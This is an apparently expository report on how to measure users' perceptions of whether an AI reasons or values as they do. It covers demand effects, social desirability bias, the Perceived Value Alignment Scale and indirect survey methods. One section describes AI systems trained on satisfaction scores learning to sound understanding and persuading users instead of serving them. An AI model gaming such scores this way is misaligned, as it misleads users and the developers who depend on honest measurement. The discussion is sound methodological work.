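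The script was flawed because it called the player "new" as well as the interviewer's own. Some participants may have favoured it because they expect new technology to be better. But both interviewers used the same words, so this can't explain why drivers chose the worse clip more often for the foreign interviewer than for the local one. The drivers saw the foreign interviewer as having higher status, but she also brought a translator, so Dell and colleagues could not separate the effect of status from the effect of having two people present.

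### What happens when participants know the hypothesis

Other researchers have measured demand effects by telling participants what result they expect. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2019) did this online with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or doing a tedious job for pay. Some participants read that the researchers expected them to give or work more than they normally would, and others read the reverse. Comparing the two groups puts limits on how far the unspoken expectations in an ordinary experiment could change behaviour.

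These statements had little effect, averaging 0.13 standard deviations across the tasks, and in most tasks the effect was not statistically significant. Participants responded much more when the researchers said "You will do us a favor if you" followed by the behaviour they wanted. The effect then averaged 0.6 standard deviations and exceeded 1 in one task. If match ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, effects of the same size would be about an eighth of a point for a stated expectation and more than half a point for a request.

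Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, found more reassuring results. They repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them the hypothesis. Those who knew it did not reliably give answers that helped confirm it. In one experiment, participants said whether they would support attacking a country that was developing nuclear weapons, and only some read that the country was a democracy. Telling participants that this fact was expected to reduce support did not increase its effect.

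Even a financial incentive did not consistently change participants' answers. Mummolo and Peterson offered some participants a 25-cent bonus if their answers supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, the bonus increased the effect of describing the country as a democracy by 14 percentage points, which shows that participants there could produce the desired result when they had a reason to. In a second experiment on the same site, the increase was smaller and borderline. Participants from the survey company Qualtrics did not detectably respond to the bonus, possibly because they were less attentive.

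The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. De Quidt and colleagues describe early results from Mummolo and Peterson as consistent with their own, since both found modest responses to a stated hypothesis. The studies also measured different things. De Quidt and colleagues' figure of 0.13 is a change in how much people gave, worked or invested. Mummolo and Peterson looked for a change in the difference between two groups, which stays the same if both groups' answers shift by the same amount.

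A wish to please can raise users' ratings of an AI without changing the difference between two versions. Suppose users would otherwise give an old system an average of 4.5 and a new one 5.0, and a wish to please adds 0.3 to both. The averages become 4.8 and 5.3, but the difference is still 0.5. Mummolo and Peterson's measure would show no demand effect, although both ratings are too high. Their findings are therefore less reassuring for a developer who reports only that users gave its AI 5.3 out of 7 than for one who compares two versions. Comparisons can also be biased, because users who know which version is new may add 0.3 to that one alone.

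Later research mostly supports the view that demand effects are small on average. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies that gave participants explicit cues about the hypothesis. Responses shifted towards the hypothesis by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. But the likely range for a new study was wide, from 0.89 standard deviations towards the hypothesis to 0.46 away from it, so participants in some studies may resist what the researcher wants.

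*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) tested 2,254 people on Prolific. The tasks were dividing money, judging a moral dilemma and reporting attitudes to a group. Learning the hypothesis changed what participants thought the study was about, but had no detectable effect on their behaviour, judgments or attitudes. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (2026), de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson review the evidence in economics and conclude that the potential impact of demand effects is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

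### Why demonstrations differ from online surveys

The effect in Bangalore was much larger than in most of the online experiments. A rough comparison treats the drivers' impressions of the two clips as a bell curve, with drivers beyond some cut-off preferring the worse clip. The foreign interviewer raised the share of these drivers from 8% to 54%, which would require moving the whole curve by about 1.5 standard deviations. That is more than ten times the average effect of a stated expectation in the online tasks, and more than twice the effect of asking for a favour.

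One reason is that people can't please a researcher without knowing what she wants. In Bangalore the interviewer made this clear by pointing to her phone, but in Mummolo and Peterson's surveys, only a third of participants who had heard nothing about the hypothesis could pick it from a list of six or seven, and many others failed to pick it even after reading it. Participants in such experiments also usually see only one version of the material, so they have to guess what the other group saw before they can work out which answer would please the researcher.

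Another reason is that disappointing someone in person is unpleasant, which people filling in a web form don't have to do. One participant in Bangalore told the interviewer that he had given his honest opinion and asked her not to be cross if it was wrong.

Uncertainty probably matters too. When the foreign interviewer had claimed the worse clip, most of the students, who were used to sophisticated technology, still chose the better one, but most of the drivers, who had less experience with it, did not. A user judging whether an AI's reasoning resembles her own has even less to go on than someone comparing two videos, so the researcher's hopes may influence her answer more.

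Being in a laboratory does not seem enough to produce large effects. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tried to distort four well-known results by pressing participants in opposite directions. They tested people in a laboratory, on Prolific and on Mechanical Turk, and all three groups responded very little. The pressure never eliminated or reversed a result. This suggests that the interviewer's personal stake in the phone mattered more than her presence, though the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

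None of these experiments asked participants whether an AI reasoned as they did, so we can't assume their figures apply to match ratings. They still give reason to trust a rating less when a development team collects it at its own demonstration than when it comes from an anonymous online survey. They also make it unlikely that demand effects alone explain the preference for Human-Reasoning AI in the pilot by Keswani and colleagues, who recruited through Prolific. Social desirability bias is harder to rule out in that pilot, because wanting human-like reasoning for bail decisions may sound more humane than not caring about it.

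### Politeness to computers

People are sometimes polite to a machine as well as to its maker. In 1999 Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney published two experiments, each with 30 participants. In the first, people worked with a text-based computer and then evaluated its performance on the same computer, on an identical one or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer rated it more favourably, as people do when someone asks for an opinion of his own work. The second experiment had the same result with computers that spoke.

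Later attempts to find this effect have had mixed results. Mikael Goldstein and colleagues reported in 2002 that people were not polite to small handheld computers. In 2023 Evelien Heyselaar repeated an early experiment from Nass's group and found that people no longer treated desktop computers as if they were human. She suggested that such behaviour may occur only with new technology.

If she is right, users may be polite to chatbots even though they no longer are to desktop computers. A chatbot talks, apologises and may have flattered the user throughout the conversation. When it asks in the same window whether it reasoned as the user would have, it is like the computer that asked about its own performance. A separate form would avoid this, although the user might still want to be kind to the people who built the chatbot.

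### Whether people are franker with a machine

People might also answer a machine more honestly, because it can't think less of them. Chang and Krosnick (2010) randomly assigned people to answer questions on a computer or to a live interviewer over an intercom, and found less social desirability bias in the computer answers. But the computer only displayed a questionnaire, so the benefit may have come from removing the interviewer. A 2014 meta-analysis by Dimitra Dodou and Joost de Winter supports that reading, as it found no difference in social desirability between computer and paper questionnaires.

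An experiment that Gale Lucas and colleagues published in 2014 is closer to being interviewed by an AI. Participants talked about themselves to an animated character on a screen. Some believed it was automated, and others believed a person was controlling it. Those who believed it was automated were less afraid of revealing things about themselves and did less to manage the impression they made. Both groups talked to the same kind of interviewer, so the difference probably came from believing that a person was listening.

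However, Lee Sproull and colleagues found in 1996 that people presented themselves more favourably to a computer with a talking face than to one that displayed the same questions as text. Giving a computer human features may bring back some of the self-consciousness people feel with a human interviewer. In one study that Bursztyn and colleagues include, people who had committed social security fraud admitted it even less often in a computer interview than in a face-to-face one. They may have worried more about who would read their answers than about what the interviewer would think.

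These interviewers were much simpler than today's chatbots, which can ask follow-up questions and respond sympathetically. A chatbot could make it easier for a doctor to say that she considers patients' age, if she trusts that her employer won't read the transcript. It could also make her less willing to say that the chatbot's reasoning seems alien to her.

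## What questionnaire scores can and cannot show

Researchers who don't want to rely on a single answer usually ask about the same thing in several ways and average the answers, which reduces the effect of a careless tick or an odd reading of one statement. But averaging doesn't remove bias, so a good questionnaire can measure a user's impression of an AI precisely even if the impression is wrong.

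### The Perceived Value Alignment Scale

In October 2026, Hegemann and colleagues published the Perceived Value Alignment Scale, which measures how closely users feel an AI's values, goals and preferences match their own after seeing it act. They collected 1,429 statements from earlier questionnaires on topics such as teamwork and shared understanding, reworded them to fit any AI system, and cut them to 274. Seven specialists in value alignment or questionnaire design then rated each statement's relevance, and their ratings reduced the list to 106.

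About 600 people rated these statements after watching or reading about one of six AI systems. The systems included a self-driving car, a care robot that enforced health goals against a patient's will, and a chatbot with harmful ideas. After removing careless answers, the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of statements whose answers rise and fall together. Two common rules for choosing the number of groups gave eight and six, but the researchers chose two because a plot showed that further groups added little. They then tested this structure on 259 other people and dropped two more statements, which left 13.

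| | Value Understanding | Value Manifestation |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Whether the AI seems to grasp what matters to the user | Whether its actions reflect what matters to the user |
| Statements | 8, all positive | 5, all negative |
| Example | "[This system/agent] can put itself in my shoes." | "[This system/agent] led me away from what I wanted." |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.890 | 0.905 |
| Correlation with trust in the system | 0.595 | 0.637 |
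| Correlation with finding it creepy | −0.449 | −0.538 |
| Correlation with a general interest in technology | 0.111 | 0.169 |

Users rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For the negative statements, the researchers subtract the answer from 6, so that a higher number always means a better perceived match. They average the positive statements into an understanding score and the negative ones into a manifestation score, then average the two for the overall score. Someone who averages 4 on the positive statements and 1 on the negative ones scores 4 for understanding, 5 for manifestation and 4.5 overall. Nobody has yet established a typical score, so Hegemann and colleagues recommend using scores only for comparisons, such as between two systems.

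Both alphas are high, but alpha rises with the number of statements. An alpha of 0.890 from eight statements implies an average correlation of about 0.50 between any two of them, while 0.905 from five implies about 0.66. The eight statements about understanding are therefore less closely correlated than the similar alphas suggest. Alpha also describes only one sitting. The researchers did not retest the same people, because they expect perceptions to change with each interaction, so the figures don't show whether a user would give the same answers a week later.

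### Better behaviour, higher scores

Hegemann and colleagues checked that scores respond to real differences by comparing better- and worse-aligned versions of two systems. They used answers from 658 people, who each saw one version. One self-driving car waited for oncoming traffic to stop before turning left, and the other made a risky turn. One travel assistant planned a budget trip to London in England, while the other chose London, Ontario, and ignored the budget.

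The better versions scored higher on both groups of statements. The researchers measured the differences with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation of the scores.

| | Value Understanding | Value Manifestation |
|---|---|---|
| Careful car compared with risky car | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Correct trip compared with wrong trip | 0.45 | 0.96 |

If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.81 means that a randomly chosen viewer of the careful car will give a higher score than a randomly chosen viewer of the risky car about 72% of the time. For a d of 0.24, the figure is 57%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

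These results show that the scale detects differences in what an AI visibly does. A viewer can see that the travel assistant chose the wrong London without knowing how it reasons. The comparisons would be better evidence about reasoning if both versions had behaved identically but for different reasons. Viewers also rated the careful car's understanding slightly higher, although they had only seen it make a left turn, so people may infer that a system understands them simply because it behaves well.

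The scale was not designed to measure cognitive alignment, and none of its statements is about whether the AI decides as the user does. The closest is "[This system/agent] knows why I prefer a certain action", but an AI could know a doctor's reasons for choosing a patient and still choose by another method. Another statement says that the AI realised that it and the user "had different approaches to achieving the goal". If the AI shared the user's approach exactly, the user might disagree with this statement, which would lower the AI's score. This statement also had the weakest link to the rest of its group.

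### Two topics or two tones

Hegemann and colleagues interpret the two groups as two parts of perceived alignment. But the statements about understanding are all worded positively and those about manifestation are all worded negatively, so the groups may partly reflect how people respond to the wording.

This has happened with other questionnaires. The System Usability Scale, a popular measure of how easy a product is to use, alternates five positive statements with five negative ones. In 2009 James Lewis and Jeff Sauro reported that it measured two things, usability and ease of learning. They changed their minds after analysing 9,156 completed questionnaires. *Revisiting the Factor Structure of the System Usability Scale* reports that dividing the statements by tone fitted the answers much better than dividing them by topic. On an index where 0.90 or more indicates a good fit, the division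 by tone scored 0.958, the division by topic scored 0.838, and a single group of all ten statements scored 0.799.

Scharowski and Perrig (2023), in *Distrust in (X)AI*, explain how wording can produce such groups. Some people read carelessly and miss that a statement is negative. Others take a word's opposite to mean something different from what the researcher intended, and people with no strong opinion may mildly agree with both versions. They cite an earlier study which found that careless answers from 10% of respondents can be enough to distort the results. Hegemann's team removed many careless answers, but such screening does not remove people who read carefully and have no strong view.

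The manifestation group originally included one positive statement: "I can influence [this system/agent]'s decision-making process and outcomes." It fitted poorly with the other statements in the second sample, so the researchers dropped it. The poor fit could be due to the statement's positive tone, or to the fact that control over an AI is a different topic from whether the AI's actions suit the user.

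The careful car raised the manifestation score more than three times as much as the other score, which suggests that the topics matter too. If both groups of statements measured the same thing in different tones, the two increases should have been similar. Tone might still explain part of the gap, since answers to negative statements may change more when the car behaves badly. There is a similar debate about trust in AI. In a study of 1,485 people, Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, found that a common trust questionnaire splits into trust and distrust, and they argue that these are separate attitudes. Researchers could settle the question for the alignment scale by writing every statement in both tones and checking whether the answers group by topic or by tone.

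Because of how the items are worded, a tendency to agree can distort the separate scores. Suppose a user would honestly answer 3 to every item but tends to agree, so she answers 4 throughout. She scores 4 for understanding, 2 for manifestation and 3 overall. The errors cancel in the overall score, but both separate scores are wrong. Hegemann and colleagues suggest that high understanding with low manifestation could mean that a system understands the user but can't act on that understanding. A user who tends to agree would produce the same pattern.

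### Precise but wrong

Collecting more answers can make a biased result more misleading. Suppose users would give a system an average score of 3.0 on a five-point scale if they judged it correctly, but a shared bias raises their scores by 0.3 points. Individual answers have a standard deviation of 1 point. Researchers usually report a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true average in 95% of studies if there were no bias. As the number of answers grows from 25 to 400, a typical interval narrows from about 2.9 to 3.7 to about 3.2 to 3.4, which excludes the correct average of 3.0.

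| Number of users | Standard error of the average | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 2.91 to 3.69 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 3.10 to 3.50 |
| 2,500 | 0.02 | 3.26 to 3.34 |

With 25 users, the interval still includes the correct value of 3.0. With 2,500, it is very narrow and nowhere near 3.0.

A bias that affects two systems equally, such as users' general wish to please, does not distort a comparison between them, but a bias that favours one of them can. In the next example, a plain system matches its users' reasoning more closely than a flattering one does.

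| | If users judged correctly | Bias of 0.3 for both | Bias of 0.2 for plain, 0.7 for flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain system | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Flattering system | 3.3 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

The unequal bias gives the flattering system an extra 0.5 points, so it leads by 0.2 even though its true score is 0.3 lower. With 100 users per system, that lead could easily be chance. With 1,000, it would be about 4.5 standard errors, and the researcher would be almost certain of the wrong ranking.

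A bias of this size is plausible, since Kadambi and colleagues found that a chatbot's warmth had an effect equivalent to about two-thirds of a point on a five-point scale. Even a bias that is equal across systems may not cancel out when their scores are compared near the top of the scale, because a system that already averages 4.9 cannot gain another 0.3.

### Noise hides links and habits create them

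Researchers also judge questionnaires by how closely the scores correlate with other measures. Noise makes these correlations weaker than the real relationships. Psychologists call this attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose users' sense of how well an AI matches them has a true correlation of 0.8 with the actual match. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.5 and the measure of the actual match has a reliability of 0.72, the observed correlation will be 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.72) = 0.48. A researcher might conclude that users are poor judges, even though measurement noise explains much of the shortfall. This calculation assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated.

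When the errors in two questionnaire scores are related, the scores can correlate even if the traits they measure don't. Suppose two questionnaires measure unrelated traits, each with a variance of 1. Some people tend to tick higher numbers than others whatever the question, and this habit adds 0.5 to the variance of both scores. Each score then has a total variance of 1.5, of which 0.5 is shared, so the correlation between the scores is 0.5 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.33.

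The people who completed the alignment scale filled in the questionnaires on trust, creepiness and technology in the same session, so a shared answering habit could have affected all the correlations. It probably doesn't explain much of the link with trust. To produce the correlation of 0.595 with trust by itself, the habit would need about one and a half times the variance of the traits, but one-eighth would be enough to produce the correlation of only 0.111 between understanding scores and general interest in technology.

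A user's liking for the particular AI is harder to rule out, because it could raise both trust and perceived alignment without affecting the user's interest in technology. Hegemann and colleagues take the moderate correlations as evidence that their scale measures something related to trust but distinct from it. That may be right, but a user who likes a system could give it high ratings for trust and alignment without having thought much about its values.

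### Confiding in an AI that seems to think alike

Perceived alignment may affect what people do even if their perceptions are wrong. Shibuya analysed a 2025 survey of 2,400 users of generative AI in Japan to see whether those who felt that an AI thought like them were more likely to confide in it. He counted users as confiding if they had consulted AI about something they couldn't tell others. He identified those who felt that an AI thought like them by whether they agreed with two statements, one about the AI's thought process and one about the logical structure of what it said. He also identified people who used AI partly because it isn't human and they don't have to worry about what it thinks.

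| | Number of people | Share who had confided |
|---|---|---|
| Neither view | 1,986 | 8.9% |
| AI thinks like me | 262 | 16.8% |
| No worry about what AI thinks | 91 | 40.7% |
| Both views | 61 | 52.5% |

People who felt that the AI thought like them, but did not value not having to worry, had confided nearly twice as often as people with neither view. The share who had confided was about six times as high among people with both views as among people with neither. Shibuya describes this as an eleven-fold increase in likelihood, but the 11.35 reported is an odds ratio, which compares the number who had confided to the number who had not in each group. Among people who valued not having to worry, those who also felt that the AI thought like them had confided more often by 12 percentage points. With groups of 91 and 61, that difference could easily be chance.

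Shibuya warns that the survey can't show cause and effect. For example, someone who has told an AI her secrets may come to feel that it thinks like her. He also had to use questions written for another purpose. Answering habits could have strengthened some of the links. Respondents selected both their reasons for using AI and their experiences with it from lists, so people who select many items would tend to appear in both groups.

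The survey did not examine how any AI reached its answers, so nobody knows whether the 323 people who saw an AI's thinking as similar to their own were right. If this feeling of similarity does encourage people to confide, a false impression could have the same effect as a correct one.

### When the score becomes the goal

Developers could also use questionnaire scores to train AI. Hegemann and colleagues suggest having users complete a six-item version of their scale after an interaction, then training a reward model to predict the users' answers. They warn that a system trained this way "may learn to appear understanding rather than to understand".

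Suppose a developer compares many versions of an AI, and each version's score is the sum of how well it fits its users' values and how understanding it sounds. If the two parts vary independently, follow bell curves and have equal variance, a version that scores 2 points above average will typically get 1 of those points from each part. But tone may be much easier to change than fit. If tone has four times the variance of fit, only 0.4 of the 2 points will typically come from better fit.

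Training on the score can make this worse than just choosing among existing versions, because training changes the system in any direction that raises the score. Phrases such as "I can see why this matters to you" may raise the score long before the system gets better at working out what users value. A scale that was valid when its creators tested it could therefore become less valid after developers train on it.

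Scores on the statements about understanding seem easier to raise with words than scores on the statements about outcomes. Hegemann and colleagues note that explanations might raise the understanding score without improving behaviour. The statements about outcomes offer some protection, since a traveller will notice a booking for the wrong city. But when nobody can easily check the result, an AI could raise those scores too by persuading users that its choice was what they wanted. Hegemann and colleagues recommend combining the scale with behavioural measures that don't depend on users' impressions, and rechecking its validity after any such training.

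### When a model answers for the user

Asking users after every conversation is expensive, so Hegemann and colleagues also suggest that a language model could read the transcript and answer the questionnaire for the user. They say it is unknown whether its answers would match the user's. The model could infer the user's and the AI's reasoning only from what each had written.

The most relevant evidence is discouraging. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) had 21 computer scientists use a research assistant that tailored reports to their interests. They then tested whether four language models could predict which parts the scientists had liked. The test included two liked parts for every part the same scientist disliked, so always guessing "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the models did significantly better than that, although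 they were given the same material as the scientists and examples to learn from.

Models match people's judgments better when those people are judging someone else's experience. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), human observers read pairs of conversations and said which system the user would find more satisfying. Two language models agreed with the observers in 59% of ratings on average, while human observers agreed with each other in 47%. But the observers were not the users, so a model could match their judgments without correctly predicting how a particular user felt.

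Cognitive alignment concerns an individual user. Chen (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested how well four models could predict real people's survey answers. None predicted individuals better than the best simple statistical method. Simulated answers also tend to vary less than real ones. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) compared real and simulated users' ratings of website tasks. The share of answers at the top of the scale varied between tasks with a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points for real users and about 9 for simulated users.

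A model's own social desirability bias could also distort its answers. In an early demonstration, *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a personality questionnaire either one question at a time or 20 at once. When it got 20 at once, its answers made it look more outgoing, more agreeable and less anxious, by an average of 1.2 human standard deviations. Seeing several questions together probably made it obvious that this was a personality test, since telling the model so had a similar effect even with a single question.

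Newer models can still change their answers greatly to look good. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 families answer as 50 invented people, first honestly and then to make the best possible impression. When the models rated statements one by one, the scores of all nine shifted significantly on all five personality traits, 45 shifts in total. When they had to choose between equally flattering statements, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant. The models were told to look good, so the experiment shows how easily the format allows such distortion, not how often it happens without that instruction.

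The bias also appears when models stand in for real people without any such instruction. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, gave three models thousands of invented profiles based on a US election survey and compared the models' answers with the real respondents' answers. On average, all three leaned towards the socially approved answer, by 0.12 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the maximum). Asking in more neutral language what "this respondent" would think brought two of the models closer to the real answers but did not help the third overall.

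Methods that make people more candid may not work on models. Survey researchers sometimes describe invented people who differ in several ways at once, so that respondents don't realise which characteristic the study is about. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, gave such descriptions to people and to 11 open-weight models. The German participants felt less close to Muslims and people from mainly Muslim countries, whereas some models rated Syrians more favourably than Poles or Ukrainians. The researchers suspect that explicitly mentioning a disadvantaged group triggers the polite behaviour that models learn in training.

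None of these experiments asked a model whether an AI had understood its user. If the same tendency applies, the model may give generous scores to an AI that sounds considerate, even when the user found it irritating. The error would probably recur across many transcripts, making it a bias that an AI trained on the scores would learn to exploit.

Hegemann and colleagues propose checking such a model against answers collected from real users about the same interactions. This would show whether the model reproduces what users say, but a model that did so perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. Its output would therefore be no more accurate than users' own judgments of whether the AI reasons as they do.

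## Asking in ways that reduce the distortion

Over decades, survey researchers have developed methods for getting honest answers to awkward questions. Anyone who asks users how well an AI's reasoning matches their own can use these methods too. Each corrects a particular fault, so the right choice depends on why the answers are likely to be wrong.

### Privacy and a neutral questioner

The simplest precaution is to let people answer alone, on a form that nobody can trace to them. *More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018) describes a study by Kreuter and colleagues that asked university graduates about poor academic results and checked their answers against the university's records. False denials were most common when an interviewer asked the questions by telephone, but they remained common without one, when graduates used an automated telephone system or a web form.

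Making ratings anonymous also keeps researchers from comparing a doctor's rating with her decisions or asking her what she meant. To allow the comparison, she could put the same random code on her questionnaire and on a set of practice cases. This would link the two without her name, though in a small department her choices might still identify her.

Strict secrecy can itself give participants cues about what the researchers want. De Quidt and colleagues cite experiments on generosity in which anonymity sometimes changed how much people gave and sometimes made little difference. They also mention George Loewenstein's suggestion that participants in one such experiment may have been responding to these cues. Telling users plainly who will see their answers is probably safer than making an elaborate show of confidentiality.

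It also helps if the person asking has nothing to gain from the answer. The men in Bangalore chose a video clip more often when the interviewer said it came from her own player. A hospital could have someone who neither built nor bought the system run the survey, and tell the doctors so.

AI companies often run their own surveys. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) cites a critique by Groves and colleagues, who found that commercial AI labs often put business interests ahead of society's needs when they consult the public. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show how much a lab's involvement changes people's answers. Independent evaluation costs money, and an outside evaluator still needs the developer's permission to examine the system.

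### Hiding each answer in a crowd

Even on an anonymous form, some doctors may not admit that they consider a patient's age. In *Randomized Response*, Warner (1965) proposed a method that protects people even when the questioner knows who they are. Each doctor spins a spinner that the questioner can't see. With probability p it lands on the sensitive statement, "Age affected my ranking", and otherwise on the opposite, "Age did not affect my ranking". The doctor answers only "yes" or "no" to that statement.

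If everyone follows the instructions, the share of doctors who say yes depends on the true share in a known way:

share saying yes = p × true share + (1 − p) × (1 − true share)

The researcher can therefore work backwards:

true share = (share saying yes − (1 − p)) ÷ (2p − 1)

Suppose p is 0.75 and 40% of the doctors say yes. The estimate is (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ 0.50 = 0.30, so about 30% of them consider age. If p were 0.5, the method would reveal nothing, because each doctor would be equally likely to say yes whether or not she considered age.

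The spinner adds noise, so the researcher needs about 4.6 times as many doctors to match the precision of a direct question that everyone answered truthfully. With n doctors, the variance of the estimate is 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ (0.50² × n), or 0.96 ÷ n, compared with 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ n, or 0.21 ÷ n, for the direct question. In a hospital with 40 doctors, the spinner method's standard error would be about 15 percentage points, which makes an estimate of 30% almost useless.

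The noise can be worth accepting in a large survey. Suppose 30% of doctors consider age, but a third of them deny it when asked directly. The direct question will then give about 20%, however many doctors answer. With 100 doctors, both methods typically miss the truth by about 10 points. With 1,000, the direct question still misses by about 10 points, but the spinner method typically misses by about 3.

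Warner's method gives a share for a group, not a score for one user. In the example, 22.5% of doctors say yes because they consider age and the spinner pointed to the first statement, while 17.5% say yes because they don't consider age and the spinner pointed to the second. So if a particular doctor says yes, the probability that she considers age rises only from 30% to 56%. This uncertainty protects her, but it also prevents anyone from using her answer to judge how well an AI matches her.

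List experiments hide individual answers without a spinner. Researchers randomly divide the doctors into two groups. One group reads four ordinary reasons for preferring a patient and reports how many affected the latest ranking, but not which ones. The other group reads the same four reasons plus age. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% of doctors consider age.

This method is easier to follow but usually noisier. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate from a survey of 1,000 doctors has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, twice that of the spinner method in the same example. A doctor who reports all five reasons also reveals that the sensitive one applies to her, so researchers try to include ordinary reasons that seldom go together.

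### The disputed record of indirect questions

The strongest evidence for these methods comes from Mississippi, where voters in 2011 rejected a constitutional amendment declaring that life begins at conception. A poll the day before the vote found that only 44% of likely voters opposed it. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2015), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, later telephoned people who had voted in 19 of the state's counties and compared their answers with the official count.

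The randomised response question used a simpler version of Warner's idea. Respondents tossed a coin in private and said "yes" if it landed heads or if they had voted for the amendment. In the list experiment, respondents counted how many of several political acts they had done. For half of them, the list included voting for the amendment. The other acts included paying union dues and giving money to a Tea Party candidate, because few people do both. The table shows the share of "no" votes implied by the raw answers, excluding people who didn't answer.

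| | Share voting against the amendment | Did not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 40% | 19% |
| List experiment | 44% | about 2% |
| Randomised response | 63% | 13% |
| Official count | 65% | |

Randomised response came very close to the official result, though some respondents seem to have misunderstood it. In a practice round, everyone should have said "yes", because all of them had voted, but about 8% said "no". Confused or cautious people who say "no" would push the estimate towards the official result regardless of how they had voted. However, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that counties with more wrong answers in the practice round did not have higher estimates of opposition.

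Höglinger and Jann reached a much less favourable conclusion. They recruited 6,505 people on Mechanical Turk to play one of two dice games in which they could cheat to win $2, then asked them, directly or indirectly, whether they had cheated. In one game the researchers could see who had cheated, and in the other they could work out the share of cheats using probability.

Two versions of randomised response did not reduce misreporting. In a third, the crosswise model, people report only whether their answers to a sensitive question and a harmless one are the same. This reduced false denials but also produced false admissions. None of the methods outperformed the direct question.

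Careless answers can produce false admissions in Warner's method too. Suppose no doctor considers age, but 10% of them answer "yes" or "no" at random. The share saying yes will be 27.5% instead of 25%, and the formula will give 5% as the share of doctors who consider age. The Mississippi study compared only totals, so false admissions and false denials could have cancelled out undetected.

The dispute continues, and *More than random responding* (Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch, 2022) defends the crosswise model and an extended version of it. The setting may also matter. Rosenfeld and colleagues think their practice round was important, and people rushing through an online survey may not bother to follow unusual instructions. Indirect questions are most useful to researchers studying cognitive alignment when the sample is large, the reason being asked about is both common and embarrassing, and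 respondents have time to practise. Researchers could compare the result with answers from a separate group asked directly.

### Pushing participants in both directions

Researchers can also find out how much users' wish to please them could have changed the ratings by using opposing statements like those de Quidt and colleagues gave their participants. A random half of users would read that the researchers expect them to rate the match higher than they normally would, and the other half would read that the researchers expect them to rate it lower. If the hidden pressure in an ordinary survey is no stronger than the pressure from these statements, the average rating users would give without pressure lies between the two groups' averages.

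The same method can test a comparison between two systems.

| | Told to expect low ratings | Told to expect high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| New system | 5.0 | 5.3 |

In the worst case for the new system, pressure has raised its rating and lowered the old one's, and the difference is 5.0 − 4.8 = 0.2. In the best case it is 5.3 − 4.5 = 0.8. The new system rates higher in both cases, so a wish to please can't explain its lead, although sampling error still might. When de Quidt and colleagues used this approach to test whether pay makes people work harder, the range was only about 11% as wide as the effect.

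The method assumes that people comply with the researcher's wishes. De Quidt and colleagues found strong support for this, on average and when they gave the same people both kinds of statement. The method also assumes that the explicit statement is at least as strong as the hidden pressure. This second assumption is reasonable for an anonymous online survey, given how little such statements usually change behaviour, but doubtful for a demonstration run by the system's own developers. For such a demonstration, researchers would need the stronger version, which asks participants for a favour and gives a much wider range.

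Bounding needs extra participants, and it measures the problem without removing it. It also doesn't measure the distortion that comes from users wanting to look fair or clever, because that desire doesn't depend on what the researcher expects.

### Balanced wording

A tendency to agree is easier to correct. If half the statements describe a match and half describe a mismatch, a user who agrees too readily will raise her score on one half and lower it on the other. For example, a questionnaire could pair "The AI gave waiting time about as much weight as I would" with "The AI and I would give waiting time very different weights". Each topic needs both kinds of statement, but neither part of the scale by Hegemann and colleagues includes both.

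Balancing positive and negative statements works less well near the ends of the scale. Suppose a user sees a perfect match and would honestly answer 5 to the positive statement and 1 to the negative one. If she leans one point towards agreeing, the 5 can't rise, but the 1 becomes a 2. After the researcher reverses the negative answer, her average is 4.5 instead of 5. Some people also misread negative statements, as they do in other questionnaires.

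Alternatively, users can choose between two descriptions, such as "It weighed these patients much as I did" and "It weighed them differently from me". Because they aren't asked whether they agree with a statement, a tendency to agree with statements can't affect their answers. But neither this format nor balanced wording corrects for politeness. A user who wants to please the developer will pick the flattering description, and on a balanced questionnaire will agree with the positive statements and disagree with the negative ones.

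### Rewarding honest answers

It is hard to pay people for telling the truth about their opinions, because nobody can check the answers. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a solution called the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. Her score has two parts:

score = log(actual share for her answer ÷ average predicted share for it) + α × the sum, over all answers, of actual share × log(her predicted share ÷ actual share)

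The average is a geometric mean, which multiplies n predictions together and takes the nth root. The positive number α sets how much accurate predictions count.

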